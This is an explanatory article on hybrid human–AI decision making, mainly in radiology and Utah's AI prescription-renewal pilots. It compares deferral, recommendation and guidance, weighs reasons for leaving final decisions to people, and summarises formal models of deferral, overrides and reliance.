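# AI guidance with a human final decision: hybrid decision making in healthcare, law and public safety

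## How decisions can be divided between a person and an AI

In hybrid decision making, a person and an AI system both contribute to a set of decisions. Examples include a radiologist reading X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas, and a judge looking at a computed risk score before ruling on bail. Most research concerns work in which mistakes have serious consequences. Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance* (2026), name healthcare, law and public safety, and add that many decisions in these fields require contextual judgement that statistical prediction does not provide.

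Hybrid decision making can divide the work between a person and an AI in very different ways. The AI may decide some cases with no person involved, propose an answer that a person may overrule, or describe the case without proposing an answer.

### One chest X-ray, four arrangements

Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues show the output of their system, ConfGuide, for a chest X-ray. The heart's shadow looks wide, which may mean the heart is enlarged (cardiomegaly). But the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back, which makes the heart look larger than it is. Suppose a doctor must decide whether this heart is enlarged.

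| Arrangement | What the AI outputs | What the doctor sees | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | "Enlarged heart", which goes straight into the patient's record | Nothing, or the finished report | No person |
| Deferral | Either a finished report or a referral to the doctor | Only the X-rays that the system refers, with no comment from the AI | The AI on some X-rays, the doctor on the rest |
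| Recommendation | "Enlarged heart", perhaps with reasons | The X-ray and the AI's answer | The doctor |
| Guidance | Features of the image that count for and against an enlarged heart | The X-ray and those arguments | The doctor |

Under full automation, if the model doesn't account for the front-to-back view, a patient with a healthy heart receives a false diagnosis, and nobody is there to notice the mistake.

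Products sold as autonomous tend to handle only some cases. Oxipit's ChestLink writes chest X-ray reports without a radiologist and carries the CE mark that medical devices need in Europe, but it produces reports only for healthy patients, according to Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* All other patients' X-rays still go to a doctor. The hospital as a whole is therefore using deferral, in which each case goes to either the AI or a person, and whichever receives the case decides it. Researchers in the Copenhagen region tried ChestLink on the X-rays of 1,529 patients, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, and the software sorted them into "high-confidence normal" and "not high-confidence normal". An X-ray with a wide heart shadow should go in the second group.

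Letting AI report some X-rays alone is attractive because it saves time. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, researcher Dr. Plesner estimated that AI could do this for more than half of all normal chest X-rays, which make up over 20% of all chest X-rays in the hospital population studied, with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice. Plesner still wanted a prospective trial before wide use.

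Deferral fails when the rule sends the wrong case to the machine. If an abnormal X-ray is sorted as normal, no doctor checks it. *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and colleagues, 2024) raises two further objections: the doctor gets no help with the cases the machine passes on, which are typically the hardest, and people will trust the machine's decisions on the rest too readily. The first objection is sound, but the second doesn't fit strict deferral well, because no doctor decides the machine's cases. It applies when a hospital asks a doctor to check and sign the machine's reports, but that arrangement is recommendation, not deferral.

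When the software makes a recommendation, the doctor looks at the film already knowing that its answer is "enlarged heart". A doctor who accepts that answer may never open the magnified view. Software can attach an explanation, but the explanation usually supports the answer, so a doctor who disagrees learns why the model chose an enlarged heart but little about the evidence for a normal one.

ConfGuide's text on this X-ray has no verdict. The argument in favour is based on a prominent right heart border and a wide heart shadow. The argument against is that the view magnifies, and that the patient may have been lying at an angle or may have extra fat around the heart. The doctor has to weigh the two, which takes more effort than accepting an answer. The text may also be false, as Banerjee, Teso and colleagues acknowledge that models of this kind can produce untrue statements about an image.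 It can also be incomplete, because ConfGuide writes arguments only about conditions that an earlier model has flagged. In their tests, the decision maker could not review the conditions that the earlier model had marked absent, so those decisions were fully automated.

### Biases, reliance and complementarity

Two biases explain much of the worry about showing people an answer. Anchoring bias is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer or number one sees, which can come from a colleague's remark as easily as from a computer. For example, a doctor who reads "enlarged heart?" in a referral letter looks for signs of enlargement and overlooks signs that the view is magnified. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It can affect people even after they have formed a view, as when a doctor who has judged a heart normal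 changes the report because the software marks the heart as enlarged. When software displays its answer before the doctor has looked, both biases can push the doctor towards that answer.

Overreliance and underreliance describe what people do, whatever the cause. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. For example, a doctor might approve the finding "enlarged heart" when the heart only looks enlarged because of how the image was taken. Underreliance means rejecting the AI when it is right, such as when a doctor dismisses a correct alert about an enlarged heart because the last five alerts were false alarms. Measuring either one therefore requires knowing which of the AI's answers were correct, not just how often doctors agreed with it.

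People who receive guidance without a recommended answer can still rely on it too much or too little, because they can believe a false statement about an image or ignore a true one. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues roughly the opposite, that neither error is possible when there is no answer to follow. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a display that gave evidence without a recommendation and found less reliance than with recommendations and slightly more underreliance. Guidance can change the balance between the two errors without eliminating either.

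Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. If a doctor alone is right on 80 X-rays in 100 and the software alone on 85, the two together must be right on more than 85 to achieve complementarity. A joint score of 83 would be an improvement for the doctor, but the hospital would make fewer errors by using the software alone. Many favourable reports about AI assistance do not apply this demanding standard and compare the assisted doctor only with the unassisted doctor. Because complementarity is measured as an average across cases, deferral can achieve it by sending each case to whichever party is better at that sort of case, with no collaboration on any single X-ray. Banerjee, Teso and colleagues call a better decision on an individual case synergy, and this is what guidance is meant to deliver.

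### What counts as guidance

Guidance is AI output with two properties. It concerns the case at hand, and it does not name the option to choose.

Guidance differs from a general guideline because it concerns a particular case. A textbook sentence explaining that front-to-back films magnify the heart applies to every such film, while a note that this film is a front-to-back view, so this heart may look larger than it is, counts as guidance. Guidance differs from a recommendation because it leaves the conclusion to the person. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, calls tools of this sort "pre-conclusive", meaning that the person uses the AI while reasoning and draws the conclusion alone. A rough test is whether someone could act on the output without looking at the case. They could copy "enlarged heart" straight into a report, but they would need to look at the film to weigh a list of features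 for and against that finding.

Much real software falls between the two, and where it falls depends on the decision being made. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a product, newly cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that detects and localises suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. A box around part of the lung is close to pure guidance for a doctor deciding which disease the patient has, since it directs attention without naming a disease. But if the doctor is deciding whether the X-ray is normal, the same box amounts to the answer "no".

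A list of likely diagnoses is a little closer to a recommendation. Miller sketches a tool for skin lesions that starts from seven possible diagnoses and puts the three likely ones in bold, without ranking them. A doctor who follows the list still has to choose among the three. Ranking the list can bring it closer to a recommendation. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) treats a ranking of hypotheses as the system's "preferences", not as a final decision. In its example, antivirals and antibiotics tie at a strength of 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator (a drug that opens the airways) at 0.31, so the doctor still has a decision to make. If antivirals alone had ranked first, the ranking would have differed from a recommendation mainly in showing the runners-up. Miller's 2023 paper counts ranked lists as a form of recommendation.

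Where a risk score falls on the scale depends on its value. A 50% probability of an enlarged heart favours neither option, while a 97% probability is close to a recommendation. Miller warns that probabilities may fix people on the most likely option just as recommendations do, and suggests that a system might use them to select the plausible options and then withhold the numbers. A score can also be used without being shown to a doctor. In *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023) studied an algorithm at two English NHS trusts. It gives an abnormality score to each chest X-ray that a general practitioner requests, with the aim of identifying the normal ones. If X-rays that score below a cutoff are not read by a human, the score becomes a rule for deferral.

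A warning flag is closest to a recommendation. When the only question is whether a condition is present, a flag indicates that it is, and the absence of a flag suggests that it isn't. The exception is a flag that only moves an X-ray up the queue, which recommends reading it sooner but doesn't recommend a diagnosis.

Draft text is harder to classify because one document can contain both guidance and recommendations. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers Aidoc's First Read, a tool that analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. Radiology reports usually have a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which gives the conclusion. Draft findings can serve as guidance, but a draft impression is a recommendation that takes effect when the radiologist signs the report.

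### From decision support systems to learning to guide

The distinction is older than today's AI. In the 1980s and 1990s, information systems researchers studied decision support systems, programs that helped managers and professionals work through a problem. Silver (1991), in *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support*, observed that these programs may steer users' judgements deliberately or by accident, and argued that designers should study both. For example, a menu steers users when it lists one option first.

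*Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance* (Parkes, 2010) summarises Silver's earlier distinction between two kinds of guidance. Informative guidance gives the user relevant material, and suggestive guidance recommends how to proceed, including on intermediate judgements. These terms do not match today's exactly. Suggestive guidance is what is now called recommendation, but informative guidance can be as general as a definition of terms, which would not meet the requirement that guidance concern the case at hand.

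Early comparisons of informative and suggestive guidance gave no clear winner. Montazemi and colleagues (1996), in *On the effectiveness of decisional guidance*, compared them on the work of 282 people, and Parkes reads the result as some support for informative guidance. A 2001 experiment by Parikh and colleagues, which Parkes also cites, found that suggestive guidance led to better decisions in less time. Parkes then asked 122 people with little experience of insolvency whether to liquidate a failing company or let it keep trading. Every version of the program ended in a recommendation. One version also offered definitions, and another suggested answers to intermediate questions, such as whether the insolvency practitioner would get paid. Suggestive guidance helped the novices most. This result is reasonable for people who lack the knowledge to use extra information, but the experiment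 used a single company, which three experts agreed should be liquidated. It could therefore show the benefit of accepting good advice, but little about the harm done when people accept bad advice.

Miller revived the question in 2023 by criticizing explainable AI, the field that tries to make a model's outputs understandable to people. Most of its tools give an answer and then justify it. Miller compares them to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to decide and why. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it. Miller proposes evaluative AI, which would work like Prudence. It would present evidence for and against competing hypotheses instead of giving one answer, and the person would choose which hypotheses to examine.

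The argument is based on the view that people respond to a puzzling observation by forming possible explanations and looking for evidence that bears on each. Miller argues that a recommendation leads doctors to try to explain the software's output when they should be explaining the patient's symptoms. He also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph, in which those who fixed on one explanation did poorly and those who merely kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that only provides support for its own answer gives little help in finding that evidence.

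Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence is more work. When Miller asked an audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But giving an opinion about two imaginary friends takes no effort, and Miller expects that users in experiments will choose less work and get worse results. Miller therefore limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions that are low-stakes, urgent or made at scale.

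Banerjee, Teso and colleagues introduced learning to guide in response to problems they saw with deferral. They train a model to produce guidance that improves people's decisions, and a person makes every decision. In the original version, the guidance was text describing the image, with no requirement to include arguments on both sides. ConfGuide adds arguments for and against, which makes it look much like evaluative AI. However, Miller wanted the decision maker to control which hypotheses are examined, while in ConfGuide a model selects them before the doctor sees anything.

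## Reasons for leaving the final decision to a person

Banerjee, Teso and colleagues acknowledge that learning to guide demands more mental effort than deferral, because the doctor has to decide every case, including those that software could have settled. They accept the extra effort because full automation of high-stakes work raises ethical, safety and legal concerns. These concerns involve several separate arguments, and an objection that defeats one may not defeat another.

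### Costly errors and missing information

The great harm that mistakes do in medicine, law and public safety is one argument for giving a person the last word, but it favours whoever makes fewer harmful errors, and that may be the software. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients scanned have cancer, and a doctor misses ten of the cancers while the software misses five, with equal numbers of false alarms. The worse a missed cancer is, the stronger the case for the software. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists reports that language models outperform physicians at gathering information, diagnosing patients and recommending treatment.

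A doctor who checks the software's answers improves the results only if they correct more errors than they introduce. If the software is right on 95 cases in 100, and the doctor corrects two of its five errors but overturns four correct answers, the two together are right on 93. The argument from high stakes therefore also needs evidence about how people perform with AI. Even if the software errs less often than a doctor, a fault in widely used software can harm patients in every hospital that runs it, whereas a doctor's blind spot harms that doctor's own patients. This is a good reason to monitor the software and to be able to switch it off, but putting a doctor on every case is only one way to do so.

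Another argument is that people know things the data omit. Since January 2026, for example, Utah has let a company called Doctronic test a chatbot that renews prescriptions using a national record of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed to each patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full medical record could add: worsening kidney tests, a recent pregnancy, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, or a hospital's note that a doctor had stopped the drug. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, says in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) that patients' histories or situations have often changed when they return after six months.

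However, better access to records would close many of these gaps in the chatbot's information. A model could read a whole record, including pages that a busy doctor would skip. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the chatbot also asks about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. Doctors don't always use the information available to them. The policy memorandum describes clinicians who approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and notes that most states let pharmacists dispense some emergency refills from the dispensing history alone.

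A text chat still can't replace a physical examination or a doctor noticing that a patient seems confused. Patients may also leave out something important that no question covers. These are strong reasons to leave the final decision to a doctor who knows or examines the patient, but weak reasons to leave it to a stranger who approves the request after reading the same information the software used.

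### Value judgements and the right to object

Many decisions depend on values as well as facts. A blood thinner makes a stroke less likely and dangerous bleeding more likely, but knowing both probabilities isn't enough to decide whether a particular patient should take it. A judge deciding on bail weighs a defendant's liberty against danger to other people. Software that outputs "prescribe" or "detain" has already applied some weighting of the possible harms and benefits, whether or not anybody chose it deliberately. This is a reason to use AI for guidance in particular, since it can describe the risks and leave the trade-off to a person. Which risks it describes can still influence the decision.

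However, people weigh values inconsistently. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months, when physicians reviewed the AI's work. The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. When the first reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two approved. The second physician therefore sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed cases. Doctors looking at the same case required different amounts of evidence before approving it.

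The sample was small, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and only disputed renewals went to a second physician, so the figures can't show how inconsistent doctors are in general. But software does have an advantage in consistency, because it can apply the same weighting to everyone, and officials can publish and debate that weighting. This matters most when the outcome depends on who decides, as when two judges would treat the same defendant differently. It matters less when the people affected want different things, since two patients with identical risks may both be right to choose different treatments.

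People should also be able to contest a decision with someone who can change it. A patient who thinks a rule is wrong for their case needs to reach somebody with the authority to set it aside. But this could happen after an automated decision, which would cost much less because a person would review only the disputed cases. The Doctronic agreement has several such provisions. The company must tell users how to complain to the state, it promises in its proposal to log every decision point, and patients keep their legal remedies.

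Human review after an automated decision is enough when the affected person learns of a mistake in time and somebody can undo the harm. A patient who is wrongly refused a refill finds out immediately and can ask a doctor, but one who wrongly receives a refill has no reason to complain until something goes wrong. A defendant can appeal against detention, but a successful appeal doesn't give back the days in jail. These cases support a right of appeal everywhere, but they justify having a person decide first only where an appeal would come too late. A human decision doesn't guarantee a hearing, since a doctor or official may refuse to reconsider.

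### Reasons that don't depend on better outcomes

If adding a doctor to an AI system left patients no healthier, the arguments about harmful errors and missing information would fail, because both assume that the doctor prevents harm. The argument for a right to contest decisions would still hold, since a defendant can have a claim to a hearing even if hearings don't make rulings more accurate. The argument about values depends on results where it claims that doctors weigh values better than software, but not where it claims that patients and their doctors are entitled to make the choice.

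Some reasons for leaving the final decision to a person don't depend on results, so they will hold however good AI becomes. But if the person makes outcomes worse, anyone who relies on such a reason has to say how much extra harm is acceptable.

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, both physicians, made a largely similar argument in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes it at length. Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. Their concern is the choice of treatment, which involves choosing which risks a patient should accept. Many patients differ from the people in clinical trials, so good doctors often depart from the technically correct answer, and someone must take responsibility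 when they do. They say that the doctor's lasting role is "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". In their view, AI can't take over that role, however accurate its diagnoses become.

Part of this argument depends on outcomes. Parsons and Rodman write that doctors who will answer for a result weigh the options differently from a system with nothing to lose, and that doctors who expect to see a patient again think about preserving the relationship. This is a prediction that having a stake improves decisions, and it could be wrong. A doctor who fears blame for a missed cancer may order a biopsy the patient doesn't need, and many emergency and telehealth doctors never see the patient again.

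The rest of the argument is that somebody must be answerable, whatever the results. This is persuasive, but it doesn't show that a doctor must decide every case, because a company can answer for automated decisions by investigating complaints, paying compensation and losing its permission to operate. Utah's AI office wants Doctronic to carry some of this responsibility. In a policy memorandum, the office proposes deleting a clause in which the company disclaims liability for malpractice, arguing that Doctronic is in effect exercising clinical judgement. However, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract.

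Patients may reasonably want a particular person who understood their choice and will talk to them if it turns out badly, which a company can't easily provide. They probably want this more for major surgery than for an acne cream.

Parsons and Rodman also say too little about the harm their position could cause. They argue that no single correct answer exists for treatment, but researchers could still compare doctors with AI by measuring how long patients live, or how many later regret the choice. If treatments chosen by AI did better by the patients' own standards, keeping the decision with doctors would harm some patients. Showing the limits of diagnostic accuracy doesn't settle whether that harm would be worth accepting.

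Their argument also rules out much current practice. They say a doctor really owns a decision only when they still reason about it and have a stake in its outcome. A doctor who approves a long queue of AI recommendations without thinking about them doesn't meet that condition. This is a reason to prefer guidance to recommendations, provided that doctors who receive guidance actually reason about the decision.

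### Where medicine already lets AI decide

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness. Digital Diagnostics' *FDA permits marketing of LumineticsCore® (formerly known as IDx-DR) for automated detection* describes the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised for sale, in 2018. The software analyses images of the patient's eyes and produces a diagnostic report without a physician's evaluation. A competing system, EyeArt, returns its report in under 60 seconds, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union* reviewed 13 certified systems available in October 2025, some of them only partly autonomous.

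In the 2018 trial of 900 primary care patients, reported in Retinal Physician, the software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. If 200 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, software with these rates would miss about 26 of them and send about 74 of the others for further examination.

Most of the arguments for a human decision are weak for this eye-screening software. A patient whose disease is missed could lose their sight, but a trial has measured how often the software misses disease, and some patients would otherwise have no eye examination at all. The software needs little context because it judges whether the images show disease above a fixed level. Its designers weighed missed cases against false alarms when they set the cutoff. Parsons and Rodman's argument hardly applies, since the software doesn't choose a treatment.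 An eye specialist can correct a false alarm, but the 26 patients whose disease the software missed would go home with a negative result and no reason to contest it.

Prescription renewal is more disputed. Doctronic's chatbot confirms the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the prescription label, checks the dispensing record and asks medical questions. It then approves the renewal or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Under the agreement, a doctor checks the first 250 patients' renewals before these are sent to a pharmacy. Doctors were still doing this seven months into the pilot, so they were making the final decisions on the AI's recommendations. In the next phase, the company plans to check only 10% of cases.

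In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme, arguing that every refill requires reassessment and clinical judgement. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was a controlled test and that a physician was reviewing every refill at that stage, and the state let the programme continue.

The argument about values has little force for most renewals, because the patient and a doctor have already chosen the drug and the dose. Utah has also reduced the harm errors can do by excluding controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Blood thinners stayed on the list, but the AI office proposed questions about bleeding before each refill and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. Delay can also do harm, and the office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't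 take medicines as prescribed. But Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, and faster renewals can help with only part of that.

The argument about missing information applies fully to Utah's pilot, which covers the management of long-term illness. Utah's AI office says a patient's history matters most in this kind of care, but it recommended encouraging access to full medical records without requiring it, partly because a strict rule could exclude people with no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The 91% agreement rate doesn't remove this worry, because the reviewers relied on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot never learned about a stomach ulcer, the reviewer might not have known either. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's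 *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit.

Utah has since approved more pilots. Legion Health plans to have AI renew psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients, who must opt in and can ask for a clinician at any time (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*). Nolla Health's pilot goes further by letting AI issue first prescriptions, but only for acne treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued, reviews prescriptions for the next 500 daily after the AI issues them, and then reviews a weekly sample.

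No doctor has already chosen the drug with the patient when a prescription is new, so the case for automating it depends much more on the stakes being low. Ethics guidance from the American College of Physicians, summarised by epocrates, would limit autonomous AI to simple, low-risk decisions and always let a clinician step in. A doctor reviewing prescriptions daily can usually stop an unsuitable acne cream before it does much harm, but a daily review could come too late for a patient bleeding on a blood thinner.

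## What formal models predict about shared decisions

A doctor who checks an AI's work can both prevent errors and introduce new ones. Which effect is larger depends on a few quantities, such as how often the doctor and the AI are each right, and on which cases. Researchers use formal models to define these quantities and work out what follows from them. The models can show which facts about doctors matter and why help that looks harmless can make decisions worse, but not how doctors actually behave.

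### The deferral rule

The simplest models concern deferral. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer as an improvement on rejection learning, which applies a fixed penalty whenever a model does not answer. That penalty does not depend on who takes over. In the paper's example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

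*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best rule for deciding when an AI should pass a case to a person. Let *m* be the chance that the AI's best answer to a case is right, and *h* the chance that the person is right on cases that look like this one to the AI. The expected error is 1 − *m* if the AI keeps the case and 1 − *h* if it passes the case on, so passing it on is better whenever *h* exceeds *m*. Because the total error is the sum of the errors on each case, making the better choice on every case also minimizes the total. If the person's time is costly, the rule compares *m* with *h* minus that cost.

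Suppose 80 of 100 X-rays are easy, and the AI is right on 95% of these and the doctor on 90%. The other 20 are hard, and the AI is right on 60% of these and the doctor on 75%. The AI alone gets 88 right and the doctor alone gets 87. If the AI handles the easy X-rays and passes the hard ones to the doctor, together they get 91 right.

The AI that works best with a human expert may perform poorly alone. Mozannar and Sontag describe an example with two groups of cases, in which the expert is always right about the larger group. A simple model trained to do well on average across both groups fits neither. Training the model together with the rule for when to defer to the expert allows it to specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

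The case for learning to guide rests on two objections to deferral, that experts get no help with the cases passed to them and that they trust the AI too much on the rest. Both come from *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, 2023). In the example above, guidance that raised the doctor's accuracy on the hard X-rays from 75% to 85% would raise the total correct from 91 to 93. But a hospital could offer guidance on just those 20 X-rays and let the AI keep the rest, so the lack of help is a reason to add guidance to deferral, not necessarily to replace deferral.

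Too much trust in the AI is a danger only if a doctor signs its decisions. In Madras and colleagues' model, a person formally issues every decision but repeats the AI's answer whenever the AI gives one. In a hospital that worked this way, doctors would sign decisions that the AI had made.

### How deferral can change the person's accuracy

The deferral rule treats the person's accuracy as fixed, whatever the AI sends them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Too Much of the Same*. They first ran three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung, because the models were less sure about the rare class.

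Collapsed lungs would still be a minority of the images on a doctor's list. If they also made up about 3% of new images, a batch of 1,000 would contain 32 of them, and the 100 images passed on would include roughly 12 to 16. Lists became very lopsided when a class was rare in training but common in use. In that situation, two of the three methods produced lists of galaxy photographs in which about 90% of the images belonged to one class.

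Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth, without telling them whether they were right. Some people saw an even mix and others saw a list that was 90% one kind. People got 72% of the smooth images right in the even mix, 62% when smooth images dominated and 79% when they were rare. The pattern was the same for non-smooth images. Because people did worse on the kind that made up most of a lopsided list, their overall accuracy was 65% or 66% on those lists, compared with 75% on the even one.

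People probably expect a mix of answers, so they start to doubt a long run of identical ones and switch when they shouldn't. In the lopsided lists, switches after longer runs were more often wrong. This analysis was exploratory, and the result is the opposite of findings on airport screeners, who tend to miss rare targets. Radiologists know that most X-rays don't show a collapsed lung, so a long run of negatives may not make them doubt their answers.

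Even so, a hospital can't safely measure a doctor's accuracy on an ordinary mix of cases and use that figure in the deferral rule, because the rule changes which cases the doctor sees. If the doctor's accuracy on the 20 hard X-rays fell by ten points, as accuracy did for smooth galaxies, the total number correct would drop from 91 to 89, only one more than the AI gets alone.

### When overruling the AI improves accuracy

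When the AI makes recommendations, the person sees every case and can overrule any answer. For yes/no decisions, the effect on accuracy follows from three numbers. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *o* the share of all cases in which the person overrules it, and *q* the share of those overrides that are right. Each right override turns an error into a correct answer, which adds *oq* to accuracy. Each wrong one does the opposite, which subtracts *o*(1 − *q*). Together they have

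accuracy = *a* + *o*(2*q* − 1).

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of cases and a person overrules it on 8% of cases. If 40% of the overrides are right, accuracy falls to 0.90 + 0.08 × (−0.2) = 0.884. If 70% are right, it rises to 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.932.

The person improves accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are right, however good the AI is. This is hard because this AI is wrong in only 10% of cases. A person who overruled it at random would be right only 10% of the time, and accuracy would fall to 0.836.

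Improving on the AI's accuracy by overruling it gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right in 99% of cases and the person still overrules it in 8%, then even if they correct every error, they also replace seven correct answers in every 100 with wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 93%.

The override rate that a court or agency might publish is only *o*, which doesn't show whether the overrides helped. The formula gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight. It also fails when there are more than two possible answers, because someone can then replace one wrong answer with another.

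### What a bare recommendation hides

To decide well when to override the AI, a person needs to know how close it was to the opposite answer. Suppose the software answers "yes" when it puts the probability of disease above 50%. The doctor then sees "no" both for a patient at 45% and for a patient at 5%.

The doctor then notices a sign in both patients that the software couldn't see. The sign is four times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, so it multiplies the odds of disease by 4 (a likelihood ratio of 4). For the first patient, the odds rise from 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, to 3.27, a probability of about 0.77. For the second, they rise from about 0.05 to 0.21, a probability of about 0.17. The doctor should overrule the software only for the first patient.

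A doctor who sees only "no" can't tell these patients apart. If "no" answers came equally often from 0.45 and 0.05 cases, the doctor's best estimate would be 0.25 before the new evidence and about 0.57 after it. Even a rational doctor would therefore overrule both answers, and would probably be wrong about the second patient. Showing the probability would solve this. Guidance might also solve it if the arguments for and against make clear how close the case is, but a list of unweighted arguments may not help.

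### Why more information can hurt

The calculation works only if the software has not already used the doctor's evidence. Suppose the evidence is a wide heart shadow, which the software used to reach 0.45. A doctor who counts it again gets 0.77 and changes "no" to "yes", although the right figure is still 0.45.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a model around this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In their model, the effect of AI assistance is the value of what the AI adds to the person's own knowledge, assuming perfect use, minus the loss from using it imperfectly. Someone who combines evidence perfectly has no such loss and can't be worse off for seeing more, because they can always ignore it. Everyone else is worse off whenever the loss exceeds the added value.

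The value an AI adds to a doctor's decision can be very different from its value by itself. An accurate AI that repeats what the doctor has already seen adds nothing, while an AI that would change no decisions by itself can add a lot. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a doctor treats only when the probability is above 50%. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability from 1% to about 17%, which is too low to treat. If the doctor has one such finding and the AI has another, independent one, together they raise it to about 80%, and the doctor treats.

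What Amin and colleagues predict for people who double-count depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

- When overlap is low, even a weak AI helps. As the AI improves, it eventually does better alone than with the person.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, a stronger one helps, and a very strong one does better alone.
- When overlap is high, the AI never helps the person. The best arrangement goes straight from the person alone to the AI alone.

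The last stage is the same in all three because the model holds the person's mistakes constant while the AI improves. If people got better at using AI, that stage would come later. The prediction is only about accuracy, so it doesn't affect reasons for having a human decide that don't depend on better outcomes.

One advantage of guidance is that doctors can learn from the text that the AI used the wide heart shadow. But they could still count the shadow twice, once from the film and once from the text.

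### Effort and the choice to accept

People may also follow an AI they know to be worse than themselves, because checking takes work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model someone who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone. A right answer earns a reward *γ*, a wrong one costs a penalty *β*, and solving the case costs an effort *λ*. Comparing the expected payoffs shows that the person does best to accept whenever

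AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*).

If the reward and penalty are both 1 and the effort counts as a loss of 0.2, the last term is 0.1. Then a person who would be right 85% of the time accepts the answer of an AI that is right 76% of the time. They aren't biased or misinformed, and better explanations of the AI's accuracy wouldn't change their choice. The term shrinks as the stakes rise for the person deciding, but stakes for other people don't affect it. A missed cancer may be a disaster for the patient but have little effect on a tired doctor.

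Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who solve a case themselves and get it right. In the model, a bonus equal to the effort cost divided by the person's chance of being right exactly removes the distortion. They tested this on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with an AI's answer and confidence level on screen. One group earned 6p for each right answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they solved the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p if they solved the image themselves and the AI had low confidence.

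| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed, on average | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses changed behaviour far more than they changed accuracy. Many people chose to solve an image and then entered the AI's answer anyway to collect the bonus. These answers made up 45% of the total when every image carried a bonus, compared with 17% when none did. One participant said they did it for the payment.

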